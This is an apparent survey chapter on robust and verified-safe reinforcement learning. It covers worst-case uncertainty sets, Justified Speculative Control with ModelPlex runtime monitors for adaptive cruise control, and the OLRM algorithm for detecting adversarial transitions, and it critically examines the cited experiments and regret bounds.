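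### The guarantee

Suppose the true model $P^0$ is fixed and the planner builds $\mathcal P$ from random observations of it. Let $z^*$ be the worst-case return that the planner calculates for its chosen policy $\pi$. Grand-Clément states the guarantee as

$$\Pr\bigl(R(\pi,P^0)\ge z^*\bigr)\ \ge\ \Pr\bigl(P^0\in\mathcal P\bigr).$$

If the true model is in the set, then by definition a policy's return under it cannot be lower than the policy's lowest return across the models in the set.

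For the right-hand side to be 95%, the set must contain the true probabilities for every state and action at once. The simplest way to arrange this is to divide the 5% chance of error equally among the state-action pairs. With twenty uncertain pairs, each gets 0.25%, and the $L_1$ radius after a hundred observations rises from 0.31 to 0.39. This increase is modest, but each pair still needs enough observations of its own.

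This guarantee is much more useful than the first section's general error bound for nominal planning. That bound has to hold for every possible MDP, so it can exceed the whole range of possible returns. The robust planner calculates the worst case for the specific problem, which may be much milder.

The guarantee covers only the expected return, so a single run can still end in a slip. It also no longer applies if the true model is outside the set, for example because the ramp has iced over since the robot collected its data. However, the policy can still achieve $z^*$ under some models outside the set, so it may do so more often than the formula guarantees.

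### Robustness and risk aversion

In *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Osogami showed that planning for a worst model is closely related to the exponential utility described in the previous section, in which the agent trusts its model $P$ and a negative number $b$ sets its dislike of unlucky runs. The equivalence rests on the identity

$$\frac1b\log\mathbb E_P\bigl[e^{bR}\bigr]=\min_Q\Bigl\{\mathbb E_Q[R]+\frac{1}{|b|}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Bigr\}.$$

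The right-hand side is a robust problem without a fixed uncertainty set. Nature may choose any distribution $Q$ over the runs that the nominal model allows, subject to a penalty that grows with the distance from $P$. The penalty for a whole run is the expected sum of the penalties for each transition.

For the original ramp, with its 2% chance of slipping, the identity shows which slip probability each choice of $b$ implies. At $b=-0.01$, nature raises the probability to 3.6%. At $b=-0.1$, nature raises it to 89%, which gives an expected return of −43.5, and adding the penalty of 31.5 gives the total of −12 from the previous section. A designer may find it easier to judge whether planning for an 89% chance of slipping is sensible than to choose $b$ directly.

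Osogami proved a similar result for certain risk measures that the agent applies step by step. For a single crossing, for example, conditional value-at-risk can average the worst 5% of outcomes. This equals the lowest expected return possible when any outcome's probability can be multiplied by up to twenty. The slip probability becomes 40%, and the expected return is −14, as before.

The same policy can therefore come from someone who trusts the model but is risk-averse, or from someone who does not trust the model. The two cases respond differently to new data, because an uncertainty set built from observations shrinks as observations accumulate, while $b$ stays at the value the designer chose.

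### What a nominal policy can lose

The case for robust planning is strongest when a small error in the model can cause a large loss. Wang and Atia give an extreme example for long-run average reward. A state gives no reward, but on each step there is a probability $\varepsilon$ of moving to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every step forever. The long-run average is 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$ and 0 if $\varepsilon$ is zero. If the true $\varepsilon$ is zero, a model that puts it at one in a million has almost exactly the right transition probabilities but predicts an average reward of 1 instead of 0. The same example is a problem for robust planning, because any set of models that includes $\varepsilon=0$ gives the state a worst-case average of 0, even if the true $\varepsilon$ is positive.

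Wang and Atia also compared nominal and robust planning on three small models. In each, one state offers a choice between two actions, and the nominal planner sets every unknown parameter to the middle of its range. The figures are average rewards per step from that state, which Wang and Atia calculated exactly:

| Model | Nominal policy, as the nominal model predicts | Nominal policy, worst model | Robust policy, worst model |
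|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary leakage | 1.5 | −2 | 0 |
| Periodic basins | 0 | −1 | −0.075 |
| Safe or risky | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In the safe-or-risky model, the safe action leads with probability 0.4 to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. The risky action leads to the same two states, but its probability of reaching the rewarding one could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The nominal planner assumes 0.5 and chooses the risky action, while the robust planner chooses the safe one.

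The periodic model is a better argument for caution. The robust policy's average reward is −0.075 per step under the nominal model and no lower under any other model in the set. The nominal planner instead chooses an action with a predicted average of 0, which leads to a state where the reward is either 1 or −1 forever, with unknown odds. Relative to the robust policy's −0.075, this choice risks a loss of 0.925 per step for a predicted gain of 0.075.

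These results show that the loss can be large, but not how often it is. Wang and Atia call the models "designed stress tests" and built them so that the middle of the range would favour the action with the lower worst case. The size of the loss also depends on how wide the ranges are, and in two of the three models the risky action's probability can be anything from 0 to 1. In the safe-or-risky model, the risky action is better whenever its probability of success is above 0.4, which is true for five-eighths of the range.

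## Trusting a verified model while observations agree with it

A robust planner prepares in advance for every model in its uncertainty set. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, instead rely on a single model and monitor whether observations agree with it. Their method, Justified Speculative Control (JSC), starts from a computer-checked proof that certain actions are safe if the model is right. While the agent's observations fit the model, it may choose only among those actions. When an observation doesn't fit, the proof no longer applies, and this evidence against the model justifies letting the agent speculate, meaning it may try any action.

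The method needs learning even when the model is perfect, because a safety proof usually allows several actions and doesn't show which of them is useful.

### A car that must not hit the one in front

The example is adaptive cruise control, where a follower car adjusts its speed to that of a leader. Let $d$ be the gap between the cars and $v$ the rate at which the gap changes, so $v$ is negative while the follower is catching up. The follower has three actions. Braking changes $v$ at rate $A$, speeding up changes it at rate $-B$, and holding leaves it constant.

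Fulton and Platzer describe the system with a hybrid program, a notation that combines a controller's separate decisions with continuous motion. Slightly simplified, theirs is

$$\Bigl(\underbrace{\bigl(a:=A\ \cup\ (?G;\,a:=-B)\ \cup\ (?v=0;\,a:=0)\bigr)}_{\text{ctrl}}\,;\ \underbrace{\{d'=v,\ v'=a\}\ \text{for at most } T \text{ seconds}}_{\text{plant}}\Bigr)^{*}$$

The sign $\cup$ stands for a free choice, a question mark for a test that must succeed before the program can continue, and the star for any number of repetitions. The controller may always brake. It may hold only when the two cars have the same speed, and it may speed up only if the test $G$ succeeds:

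$$d+vT-\tfrac12BT^2\ \ \ge\ \ \frac{(v-BT)^2}{2A}.$$

The left side is the gap after $T$ seconds of speeding up. The right side is how much further the gap would shrink if the follower then braked. Suppose $A=2$, $B=1$ and $T=1$, in metres and seconds, and the follower is closing at 6 metres per second. If it brakes at once, the gap shrinks by 9 metres. If it speeds up for one second before braking, the gap shrinks by 6.5 metres during that second and the closing speed rises to 7 metres per second. The gap then shrinks by another 12.25 metres during braking, for a total of 18.75 metres. So the follower may speed up at a gap of 19 metres but not at 18.

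The safety claim is a formula of differential dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about such programs:

$$\text{init}\ \rightarrow\ [(\text{ctrl};\text{plant})^{*}]\ \text{safe}.$$

The square brackets mean "after every possible run". Here "safe" means $d\ge 0$, and "init" requires $d\ge v^2/(2A)$, so that braking can still prevent a crash.

To prove a claim about any number of repetitions, one looks for a loop invariant $J$, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after each round and implies safety. For the car, $J$ is again $d\ge v^2/(2A)$. The margin, $d-v^2/(2A)$, changes at rate $v(1-a/A)$, which is zero under braking, so braking never reduces it. Holding doesn't either, since $v$ is then zero. Speeding up can reduce the margin, but $G$ ensures that it is still at least zero after $T$ seconds. It can't fall below zero in between, because it rises while $v$ is positive and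 falls while $v$ is negative, so its lowest point is at one end of the interval.

The proof covers every sequence of choices the controller allows, including braking forever, which Fulton and Platzer call safe but inefficient.

### Two monitors

The proof is about a program, but the car follows a learned policy on a real road. The policy might choose an action the program excludes, or the cars might move in ways the differential equations don't predict. JSC has a runtime test for each.

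The controller monitor, $CM(u,s)$, returns true if the program permits action $u$ in state $s$. For the car, braking always passes, speeding up passes if $G$ holds, and holding passes if $v=0$.

The model monitor, $MM(s,u,s^+)$, returns true if the program permits $u$ and its equations can lead from the old state $s$ to the new state $s^+$. After $t$ seconds of braking, the test is

$$0\le t\le T,\qquad v^+=v+At,\qquad d^+=d+vt+\tfrac12At^2 .$$

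If the gap was 20 metres and the follower was closing at 6 metres per second, then after one second of braking the gap should be 15 metres. If the measured gap is 13 metres, the monitor returns false.

The monitor has to compare successive states so that it can catch a departure from the model while the loop invariant still holds. Checking only whether the car is still safe would catch the problem too late, as Mitsch and Platzer (2016) explain in *ModelPlex*, using a water tank that must not overflow. A monitor that checks for overflow returns false only once the tank has overflowed. Checking the loop invariant is no better, since the proof guarantees nothing about the controller once the invariant has failed.

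ModelPlex, their method, derives both monitors by theorem proving. The safety proof shows that all runs of the program are safe. ModelPlex then sets the theorem prover a different problem, which is to show that some run leads from the old state to the new one. In the logic this is

$$\langle(\text{ctrl};\text{plant})^{*}\rangle\,(d=d^+\ \wedge\ v=v^+),$$

where the angle brackets mean "after at least one run". A car can't evaluate this quickly, because it contains a loop and differential equations. The prover therefore takes it apart. It replaces the loop with a single round, each free choice with an "or", each test with the condition tested, and the differential equations with their solution. For the controller monitor it skips the motion altogether.

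The remaining condition is ordinary arithmetic about the two states. The prover can't finish the proof because the condition is true for some pairs of states and false for others. ModelPlex uses this unproved condition as the monitor, and the car completes the proof while driving by evaluating the condition with its measurements. Since every proof step used a valid rule of the logic, a result of "true" guarantees that the transition fits the model.

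Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the first state satisfies the initial condition and every transition so far has passed the model monitor, the present state is safe. Extending this guarantee to the next state requires the controller monitor and the assumption that the model will remain correct.

### The algorithm

JSC wraps these tests around any reinforcement learning algorithm. In state $s_i$, the learner chooses its action $u_i$ from the set

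$$\{\,u:\ CM(u,s_i)\ \ \text{or}\ \ \text{not } MM(s_{i-1},u_{i-1},s_i)\,\}.$$

The agent first checks whether its last action led from the previous state to the present one in a way the model can explain. If so, it discards every action that fails the controller monitor and lets the learner choose among the rest. If not, the learner chooses from all the actions. The agent then acts, observes the result, updates its Q-table or neural network, and starts again. On the first step there is nothing to check, and the model monitor counts as true. (The printed pseudocode never updates the stored action after that, which must be a slip, since the formal definition uses the latest one.)

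Fulton and Platzer lift the restrictions on the agent when the monitor fails, whereas in Mitsch and Platzer's original design a failed monitor triggers a fail-safe action that was proved safe in the model. Fulton and Platzer reason that a proof about a wrong model is a poor basis for ruling actions out. On ice, for example, the hard braking that was proved safe in the model may start a skid. But a model that is wrong in one respect is often right in others, and braking is usually still a good idea when a car is too close to the one in front.

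The test uses only the last transition. If one observation contradicts the model and the next agrees with it, the agent immediately trusts the model fully again. Ten violations in the last hundred steps have no more effect than one. This lets the agent recover at once from a passing disturbance.

However, the agent can start trusting the model again when the safety proof no longer applies. Suppose the follower is closing at 6 metres per second and a fault suddenly cuts the gap from 12 metres to 8. The model monitor returns false once. If the follower then brakes, the cars move exactly as the equations predict, and the monitor returns true from then on. But braking needs 9 metres, so the follower hits the leader two seconds later. To know whether the proof applies again, the agent would also have to check the invariant.

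### What the theorem covers

Fulton and Platzer define exactly what it means for a model to be right. Let $R_{\text{ctrl}}$ be the set of pairs of states that the controller part of the program can connect, and $R_{\text{plant}}$ the same for the motion. Write $u(s)$ for the state just after the agent has selected action $u$, and $E(s,u)$ for the state in which the environment then puts it. The program accurately models the environment if, for all states $s$ and actions $u$,

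$$(s,u(s))\in R_{\text{ctrl}}\ \ \Longrightarrow\ \ (u(s),E(s,u))\in R_{\text{plant}} .$$

The definition applies only to actions that the controller permits, so the model may be completely wrong about the others. For permitted actions, the real next state only has to be one of those that the model allows, so the model does not have to predict a single outcome.

The theorem says that if the safety formula is valid and the program accurately models the environment, every state that JSC reaches is safe, during learning as well as afterwards. (The printed theorem doesn't list accuracy among its assumptions, but its title and the sentence after it make the condition clear.)

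Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, write out a short proof for a closely related method. It goes by induction:

1. The first state satisfies "init", which implies the invariant $J$.
2. Suppose $J$ holds now. The action has passed the controller monitor, so the program's controller could have chosen it.
3. The model is accurate, so the next state is one that the program could reach.
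4. $J$ survives every round of the program, so it holds in the next state, and $J$ implies safety.

If the model is not accurate, the third step fails. The next state could then be anything, and the induction can't restart later, because it needs $J$ to hold at the point where it resumes. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the transition on which the model fails or about anything after it. Mitsch and Platzer say that "all bets are off" for a system that does not fit its model. Even the agent's last trusted action could be unsafe, because the controller monitor approved it before the car moved and the model monitor could check it only afterwards.

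They propose a prediction monitor as a partial remedy. Before each action, the monitor checks whether any deviation from the model up to a stated size could make the next state unsafe, and if so, the fail-safe controller takes over. This is worst-case planning one step ahead over a small uncertainty set. It protects the system from the first bad transition, provided that someone can bound the deviation in advance.

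The theorem also proves little about the model monitor. If the model is accurate and the monitor is exact, the monitor never returns false, so the agent never speculates and the controller monitor alone keeps it safe. Hunt and colleagues leave the model monitor out and assume that the model is right.

Fulton and Platzer mention that some ModelPlex monitors are conservative and can give false alarms. In the original design, a false alarm only reduces efficiency, because the system brakes unnecessarily. In JSC, it allows every action, including unsafe ones, in an environment where the safety proof still applies. JSC's guarantee therefore requires a model monitor without false alarms. Such a monitor is possible for cruise control because the equations have an exact solution, but rounding errors or a noisy sensor could still cause false alarms.

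### The cruise-control experiments

Fulton and Platzer used a simulator to compare JSC, with ordinary Q-learning as its learner, with Q-learning alone. After training, they ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those where even full braking would end in a crash. In each run, the follower could crash, fall so far behind that it lost the leader, or keep a steady distance. In a second version, the simulator had a 5% chance of cutting the gap by 2 units, which the model doesn't allow for.

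| Environment | Training steps | Method | Crash | Fall behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 1,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| Accurate model | 1,000 | Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| Accurate model | 100,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model | 100,000 | Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% errors | 1,000 | JSC | 3 | 12,539 | 306 |
| 5% errors | 1,000 | Q-learning | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
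| 5% errors | 100,000 | JSC | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% errors | 100,000 | Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

With an accurate model, JSC never crashed during or after training, as expected from the theorem. The paper's text describes JSC as having significantly fewer fall-behind states than Q-learning, but the paper's table, which is more reliable, shows nearly six times as many after 1,000 steps. Most of the runs that crashed under Q-learning ended under JSC with the follower losing the leader. Under both methods, about 98% of the runs that didn't crash fell behind.

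JSC produced more steady runs, 289 against 42, so it was better on the two outcomes that matter most. But it was still far from a useful cruise control, because it kept a steady distance for only 2% of the starting states, and for under 4% after 100,000 steps.

The baseline in this comparison is also weak. With three actions in each of 12,848 states, the Q-table has more than 38,000 entries, and 1,000 steps of training can have updated at most 3% of them. The difference between the methods at that stage therefore comes almost entirely from the controller monitor rather than learning. Even after 100,000 steps, plain Q-learning crashed from 82% of the starting states.

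Hunt and colleagues later used a stronger learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which trains a neural network, and gave it camera-like images instead of exact positions. In their version of cruise control, the unprotected learner took 13,983 unsafe actions during training and reached a reward of 529. With the controller monitor, it took none and reached 967. This suggests that the poor following in 2018 was mostly due to the learning algorithm, and that blocking unsafe actions need not make a policy overly cautious.

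The results with injected errors are encouraging but narrow. JSC crashed from at most 7 starting states at any length of training, and Fulton and Platzer attribute all of these crashes to the injected faults. But these faults are about the mildest kind of model error for JSC, because each is small and lasts only one step, after which the model is right again. A lasting error, such as weaker braking on a road that stays icy, would be a harder test.

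They also tried a variant, JSCQ, for the periods when the model monitor returns false. It turns the monitor's yes-or-no answer into a distance from the nearest behaviour that the model can explain, and rewards the agent for reducing that distance. The agent then has a reason to head back to where its proof applies. The numbers of crashing states were:

| Perturbation | JSC | JSCQ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
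| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

The idea is sensible, but the evidence is weak. If crashes behave like independent rare events, chance alone would typically make two counts of this size differ by about 9, and the largest difference here is 7. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary.

The experiments include no agent that follows Mitsch and Platzer in braking whenever the model monitor returns false, so they can't show whether speculation helps. It might well hurt in this environment. Suppose a fault cuts the gap from 12 metres to 10 while the follower is closing at 6 metres per second. Braking at once stops the approach with a metre to spare, but speeding up for one second, which JSC now permits, makes a crash unavoidable.

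### A simulator that did not fit the model

The 2018 experiments used a simulator built to match the model. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied JSC to a highway simulator written by others. They proved a controller safe for a single lane in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and trained a neural network to drive. Early tests showed that the simulator differed so much from the model that the model monitor would have switched JSC off in most of the state space.

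Prebet and colleagues responded by relaxing the monitor so that it checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. Mitsch and Platzer had rejected this kind of test as insufficient on its own. Even with the relaxed monitor, Prebet and colleagues had to loosen the speed limits because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range.

Even so, JSC prevented every crash in tests where the car in front made an emergency stop. The network alone crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, because hard braking was rare in its training, and adding JSC raised the average reward from 5.44 to 16.47. All the runs began in states from which a crash is avoidable according to the model. A simpler safeguard, which replaces any unsafe action with a fixed fallback, had the same crash rate and average reward. The improvement therefore came from the controller monitor, and the results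 are not evidence for or against speculation.

A mismatch between the model and the observations also doesn't show which is wrong. In a second experiment, Prebet and colleagues found simulated crashes that happened even when the car braked as the proof requires. They traced these crashes to the simulator, which moved the cars in steps that were too coarse, and the crashes disappeared with finer steps. The researchers assumed throughout that the model was right because it followed the written specification, but they admit that this assumption will not always hold.

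### The worst case inside the model

The verified model in JSC is itself a worst-case model over the behaviours it allows. The safety formula covers every run of the program, so one unsafe run makes it false, however unlikely that run is. Neither the model nor the proof uses probabilities. In the highway model, the car in front may brake as hard as it physically can at any moment, and the proof assumes that the follower's brakes deliver only their guaranteed minimum.

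This resembles Heger's criterion, except that JSC uses the worst case only to rule out actions, not to rank them. JSC is therefore a case of the constrained reinforcement learning described earlier, with a theorem prover supplying the constraint.

The caution built into the model has a price. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, whose work builds on JSC, warn that a conservative model can make the protected system overly cautious. In their simplest example, a train must stop before a point $e$ on the track. From position $x$ and speed $v$, it may accelerate at rate $A$ only if

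$$x+vT+\tfrac12AT^2+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\ \le\ e,$$

and otherwise it has to brake. Here $B$ is the braking rate that the train can count on. If engineers know only that it lies between 0.5 and 1 metre per second squared, the proof has to use 0.5, and the stopping distance from 20 metres per second is 400 metres where 200 might have been enough. Feng and colleagues reduce this cost by tightening such bounds during the journey, as the train measures how it actually responds.

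The designer of a monitored system thus faces much the same choice as the designer of an uncertainty set. The more behaviours the model allows, the less often observations will contradict it, but the fewer actions the agent is permitted. Mitsch and Platzer recommend including the expected sensor errors and disturbances in the model, because with an exact model the system would switch to its fail-safe controller too often.

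In a model of this kind, every transition is also either possible or impossible. If a robot's chance of slipping rises from one in fifty to one in five, no single slip contradicts a model that allows slips. Detecting the change requires statistics over many transitions, which JSC doesn't collect.

Fulton and Platzer also leave room for worst-case planning. They suggest combining their method with others "to perform more robust decision making when the model monitor is already violated". After the first violation, an agent could follow a minimax policy over an uncertainty set. It could also fall back on other candidate models, an extension that Fulton and Platzer made in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In the example where a fault has cut the gap to 10 metres, a robust planner would brake if the brakes still work and speeding up still closes the gap in every model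 in its set.

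## Learning which transitions are adversarial and which are ordinary chance

JSC judges each transition separately, so it can't detect that a robot has started to slip more often. *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013) proposed a method that can detect this by adding up results over many transitions. The agent initially assumes that every transition is ordinary chance. It plans for the worst only where results keep falling short of what it expected.

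### Two kinds of state-action pair

In this setting, each state-action pair is either stochastic or adversarial. A stochastic pair has fixed transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. At each visit to an adversarial pair, an adversary (the "nature" of robust planning) may pick any distribution from the pair's uncertainty set $U(s,a)$, and the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent knows the uncertainty set for each pair, but not which pairs are adversarial. It observes the next state and the reward, but not the underlying probabilities.

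A state-action pair can count as adversarial even when nobody is hostile. *Practicable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu, 2018), a talk on the same research, gives the example of a mail-order company deciding whether to send a customer a catalogue. The company describes customers by how recently, how often and how much they have bought. Two customers with the same record can behave quite differently, so the chance of an order may vary between mailings for reasons the model leaves out.

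A robust planner treats every pair as adversarial, which can be needlessly cautious. In the ramp example, crossing earns 10, slipping loses 50 and the detour earns 5. If the set allows slip probabilities up to 50%, crossing is worth −20 in the worst case, so the planner takes the detour on every run. But if the ramp is stochastic, with a 2% chance of slipping, the detour earns 3.8 less per run on average than crossing would. The planner never corrects this because it doesn't use the results to revise the set.

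### What goes wrong when the agent assumes chance everywhere

The opposite simplification is to treat every state-action pair as stochastic and use an ordinary learning algorithm, such as UCRL2 (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010). Lim and colleagues built an example in which this fails.

A starting state offers three actions. Action 1 earns 0.18 per step on average. Action 2 leads to a junction X, from which the agent reaches either a good region that pays 0.25 per step or a second junction, Y. Action 3 leads straight to Y, and from there the agent reaches either a good region that also pays 0.25 or a bad region that pays 0.01. The adversary controls both junctions and could always send the agent to the bad region, so the minimax policy is to take action 1. (In the paper's notation the three rewards are $g^*$, $g^*+\beta$ and $g^*-\alpha$, with $g^*=0.18$, $\beta=0.07$ and $\alpha=0.17$.)

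At first the adversary is kind, and the agent spends $N$ steps on each of the two risky actions. Then the adversary changes both junctions, and the agent spends another $N$ steps on action 2:

| Phase | Action | Steps | Route | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $N$ | X, good region | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | $N$ | Y, good region | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | $N$ | X, Y, bad region | 0.01 |

The agent has now earned $0.51N$, which is $0.03N$ less than action 1 would have earned, but it still prefers action 2. Junction Y has led to the good region half the time and to the bad region half the time, so the agent values Y at 0.13. Junction X has led to the good region half the time and to Y half the time, so the agent values X at $(0.25+0.13)/2=0.19$, which is more than the 0.18 for action 1.

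The actual average from action 2 is only 0.13. The agent's estimate is wrong because it assumes that what happens at Y doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Under that assumption, action 2 would end in the bad region a quarter of the time, but it has done so half the time because Y turned bad exactly when X began to lead to Y.

The loss is 0.01 per step over the $3N$ steps for any $N$, so the regret grows linearly with the length of the run. More data don't help, because the adversary can make both phases longer. The same construction works whenever $\alpha$ is between $2\beta$ and $3\beta$.

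### OLRM

Lim and colleagues' algorithm, OLRM, is UCRL2 with an added check. It works in episodes of $T$ steps, with known rewards between 0 and 1. It keeps a list $F$ of pairs that it regards as adversarial, which is empty at the start, and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute a policy that is pessimistic about the pairs in $F$ and optimistic about all others.
2. Follow the policy until the number of visits to some pair has doubled, or until a pair fails the check.
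3. If a pair has failed, add it to $F$. In either case, return to step 1.

To compute the policy, the agent works backwards from the end of the episode. For a pair that is not in $F$, it uses the observed frequencies $\hat P$ and adds a bonus:

$$\tilde Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde V_{t+1}(s')+T\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2SATk^2}{\delta}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of visits to the state-action pair, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $k$ counts the policies so far, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. The bonus is large for pairs that the agent has rarely tried, so the agent tries them, and either they turn out well or the bonus shrinks. For a pair in $F$, the agent leaves out the bonus and uses the worst case over $U(s,a)$, as in the robust Bellman equation.

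In both cases the agent caps the result at $T-t$, the most it could earn in the remaining steps. The value $\tilde V_t(s)$ is the largest $\tilde Q_t(s,a)$ over the actions.

The check compares the value that the agent expected from each transition with the value of the state it actually reached. For visit $j$ to a pair, let $\hat P_j$ and $\tilde V_j$ be the estimated probabilities and next-step values that the agent was using at the time, and let $s'_j$ be the state it reached. After $\tau$ steps in total, the pair fails if

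$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_{s'}\hat P_j(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde V_j(s')-\tilde V_j(s'_j)\Bigr]\;>\;5T\sqrt{nS\log\frac{4SAT\tau^2}{\delta}} .$$

In the ramp example, with rewards not scaled to between 0 and 1, an agent that expects a 2% chance of slipping values a crossing at 8.8. Each safe crossing subtracts 1.2 from the sum and each slip adds 58.8. At the expected slip rate, the sum averages zero, with random fluctuations that grow roughly as $\sqrt n$. If the slip rate rises to 20%, the sum grows by 10.8 per crossing on average, and because this growth is linear, the sum eventually overtakes the threshold.

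OLRM's check reacts only when the agent is getting less than it expected, and does not test whether transitions look random. If the robot slipped on exactly every fiftieth crossing, the pattern would clearly not be chance, but the sum would stay small and the ramp would pass. The ramp would also pass if the robot stopped slipping altogether. JSC's model monitor, by contrast, would reject even a harmless transition if the model doesn't allow it. Lim and colleagues justify OLRM's approach with the saying "if it is not broke, don't fix it".

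### The regret bound and its benchmark

For each episode, Lim and colleagues measure regret against a minimax policy that knows which pairs are adversarial, and also knows the true probabilities of all the stochastic pairs. The reference value is that policy's worst-case expected return from the state in which the episode starts. The regret is this value minus the reward the agent actually collects. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total over $m$ episodes is at most of order

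$$S\,T^{3/2}\sqrt{A\,m},$$

up to logarithmic factors.

This is the same order that UCRL2 achieves when every pair is stochastic. In the longer journal version with the same title, Lim, Xu and Mannor (2016) conclude that an agent can learn how much protection it needs at "virtually no extra cost".

The proof has three main parts. First, the probability that any stochastic pair ever fails the check and enters $F$ is at most $2\delta$. Second, the agent's values are at least as high as the minimax values, even for adversarial pairs it hasn't yet found, so the regret is at most the gap between the reward the agent expects and the reward it gets. Third, an adversarial pair can add only a limited amount to this gap before it's detected. As long as the pair passes the check, its total shortfall is below a threshold that grows only as $\sqrt n$, and once it fails, the agent plans for its worst case.

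Regret here is measured against the minimax value. Suppose the ramp is adversarial with slip probabilities up to 50%, but the adversary chooses 2% every time. The minimax value is still 5, from the detour, so an agent that always takes the detour has no regret, although crossing would have earned 8.8 on average. Lim and colleagues chose this benchmark because Yu and Mannor had shown in 2009 that an agent can't in general match the best fixed policy in hindsight when transitions change arbitrarily. OLRM may still earn more than the minimax policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

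### The simulation

Lim and colleagues tested OLRM2, a version for runs without episodes, on the three-action example. The adversary turned hostile partway through a run of several million steps. OLRM2 ended with more total reward than the minimax policy, while UCRL2 ended with less. A standard robust planner that treated every state-action pair as adversarial did poorly.

The example's numbers show why OLRM2 can beat the minimax policy. The agent gains $0.14N$ relative to action 1 over $2N$ good steps, then loses 0.17 per step after the breakdown. It stays ahead if it gives up action 2 within about $0.82N$ steps of the breakdown. An agent that uses UCRL2's estimates without the bonus would continue with action 2 for about $1.17N$ steps and end up $0.06N$ behind.

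In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, one reviewer called the test a single toy problem designed to make UCRL2 fail, and another thought the paper would be better without it. Lim and colleagues replied that it was a proof of concept for a mainly theoretical paper. That seems fair, but it means the experiment gives little evidence of how OLRM would do on a problem that wasn't built for it.

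### Slow detection and irreversible harm

The check needs a lot of data. With five states, three actions, ten-step episodes, $\delta=0.05$ and a million steps so far, the threshold is about $680\sqrt n$. Each transition can fall short by at most 9, so a pair needs about 5,700 visits before it can fail, even if every visit goes as badly as possible.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether an adversary could behave well until the threshold was too high to reach. Lim and colleagues answered that the sum can grow in proportion to $n$ while the threshold grows only as $\sqrt n$, so a hostile adversary can't avoid detection indefinitely. This is correct, but a long period of good behaviour delays detection. After a million harmless visits, the pair would fail only after at least another 75,000 of the worst possible visits.

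This doesn't violate the regret bound, because the loss is small compared with the length of the run. For the same small problem, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret per episode is $274/\sqrt m$ after $m$ episodes, which falls below 1, out of a possible 10, only after about 75,000 episodes. A surgical robot will never run that many episodes, though a web shop might in a day.

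An agent can't spread the loss from an irreversible accident over later episodes, and OLRM has no constraint that forbids such accidents. Its optimism leads it to try actions it knows little about, including adversarial ones. Making the penalty for an accident very large doesn't help much either. The bound applies only to rewards between 0 and 1, so a designer has to rescale them. If the penalty for a slip on the ramp were 5,000 instead of 50, the range of rewards would be over eighty times larger, and so would the bound in the original units.

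The theory also largely leaves out the problem of traps. For OLRM2, Lim and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. For OLRM, an episode may start where the last one ended, and the benchmark starts there too. An agent that has fallen into a trap is therefore compared with a minimax policy in the same trap, which is the weakness of regret described in the first section.

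OLRM cannot remove a pair from the list. If the ramp is icy for one winter and fails the check, the agent will plan for the worst on it from then on, even in summer. JSC, by contrast, relies on its model again after one good transition.

### Learning the uncertainty sets

The NeurIPS reviewers' main objection was that the designer has to supply the uncertainty sets. One reviewer found it odd that an agent would know exactly what an adversary can do but not know the ordinary probabilities. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2017) makes the similar point that if every state-action pair is adversarial, OLRM's agent already knows the worst case, so it only needs to plan and has nothing to learn.

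In 2013, Lim and colleagues reported similar preliminary results for nested sets, each containing the one before. Xu's 2018 talk gives the details. When a pair fails the check, the agent assigns it the smallest candidate set consistent with its results. The agent then compares the pair's later results with the worst case in that set, and moves to a larger set if they fall short of it.

On the ramp, the candidate sets might allow slip probabilities of up to 5%, 10% and 50%. Under the first set, crossing is worth at least 7, so the agent keeps crossing. It moves to the second set only if slips are too frequent for the first. Crossing is then worth 4 in the worst case, and the detour is better. The original OLRM would have moved straight to the 50% set.

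With at most $C$ candidate sets per pair, the regret is of order $T^{3/2}(\sqrt S+\sqrt C)\sqrt{SAm}$, so a moderate number of candidates adds little to the regret. If the set can have any size within a range, the bound has a term that grows as the number of steps to the power 2/3. For a million steps, the 2/3 power is 10,000 and the square root is 1,000.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, drop the requirement that the candidates be nested. They call the 2013 setting "a very narrow special case" of theirs, because there each pair has either a single distribution or a set that the agent already knows. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how the robot moves and how the objects it handles behave, but the best available description of people's behaviour is a set of distributions, which the robot has to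 learn.

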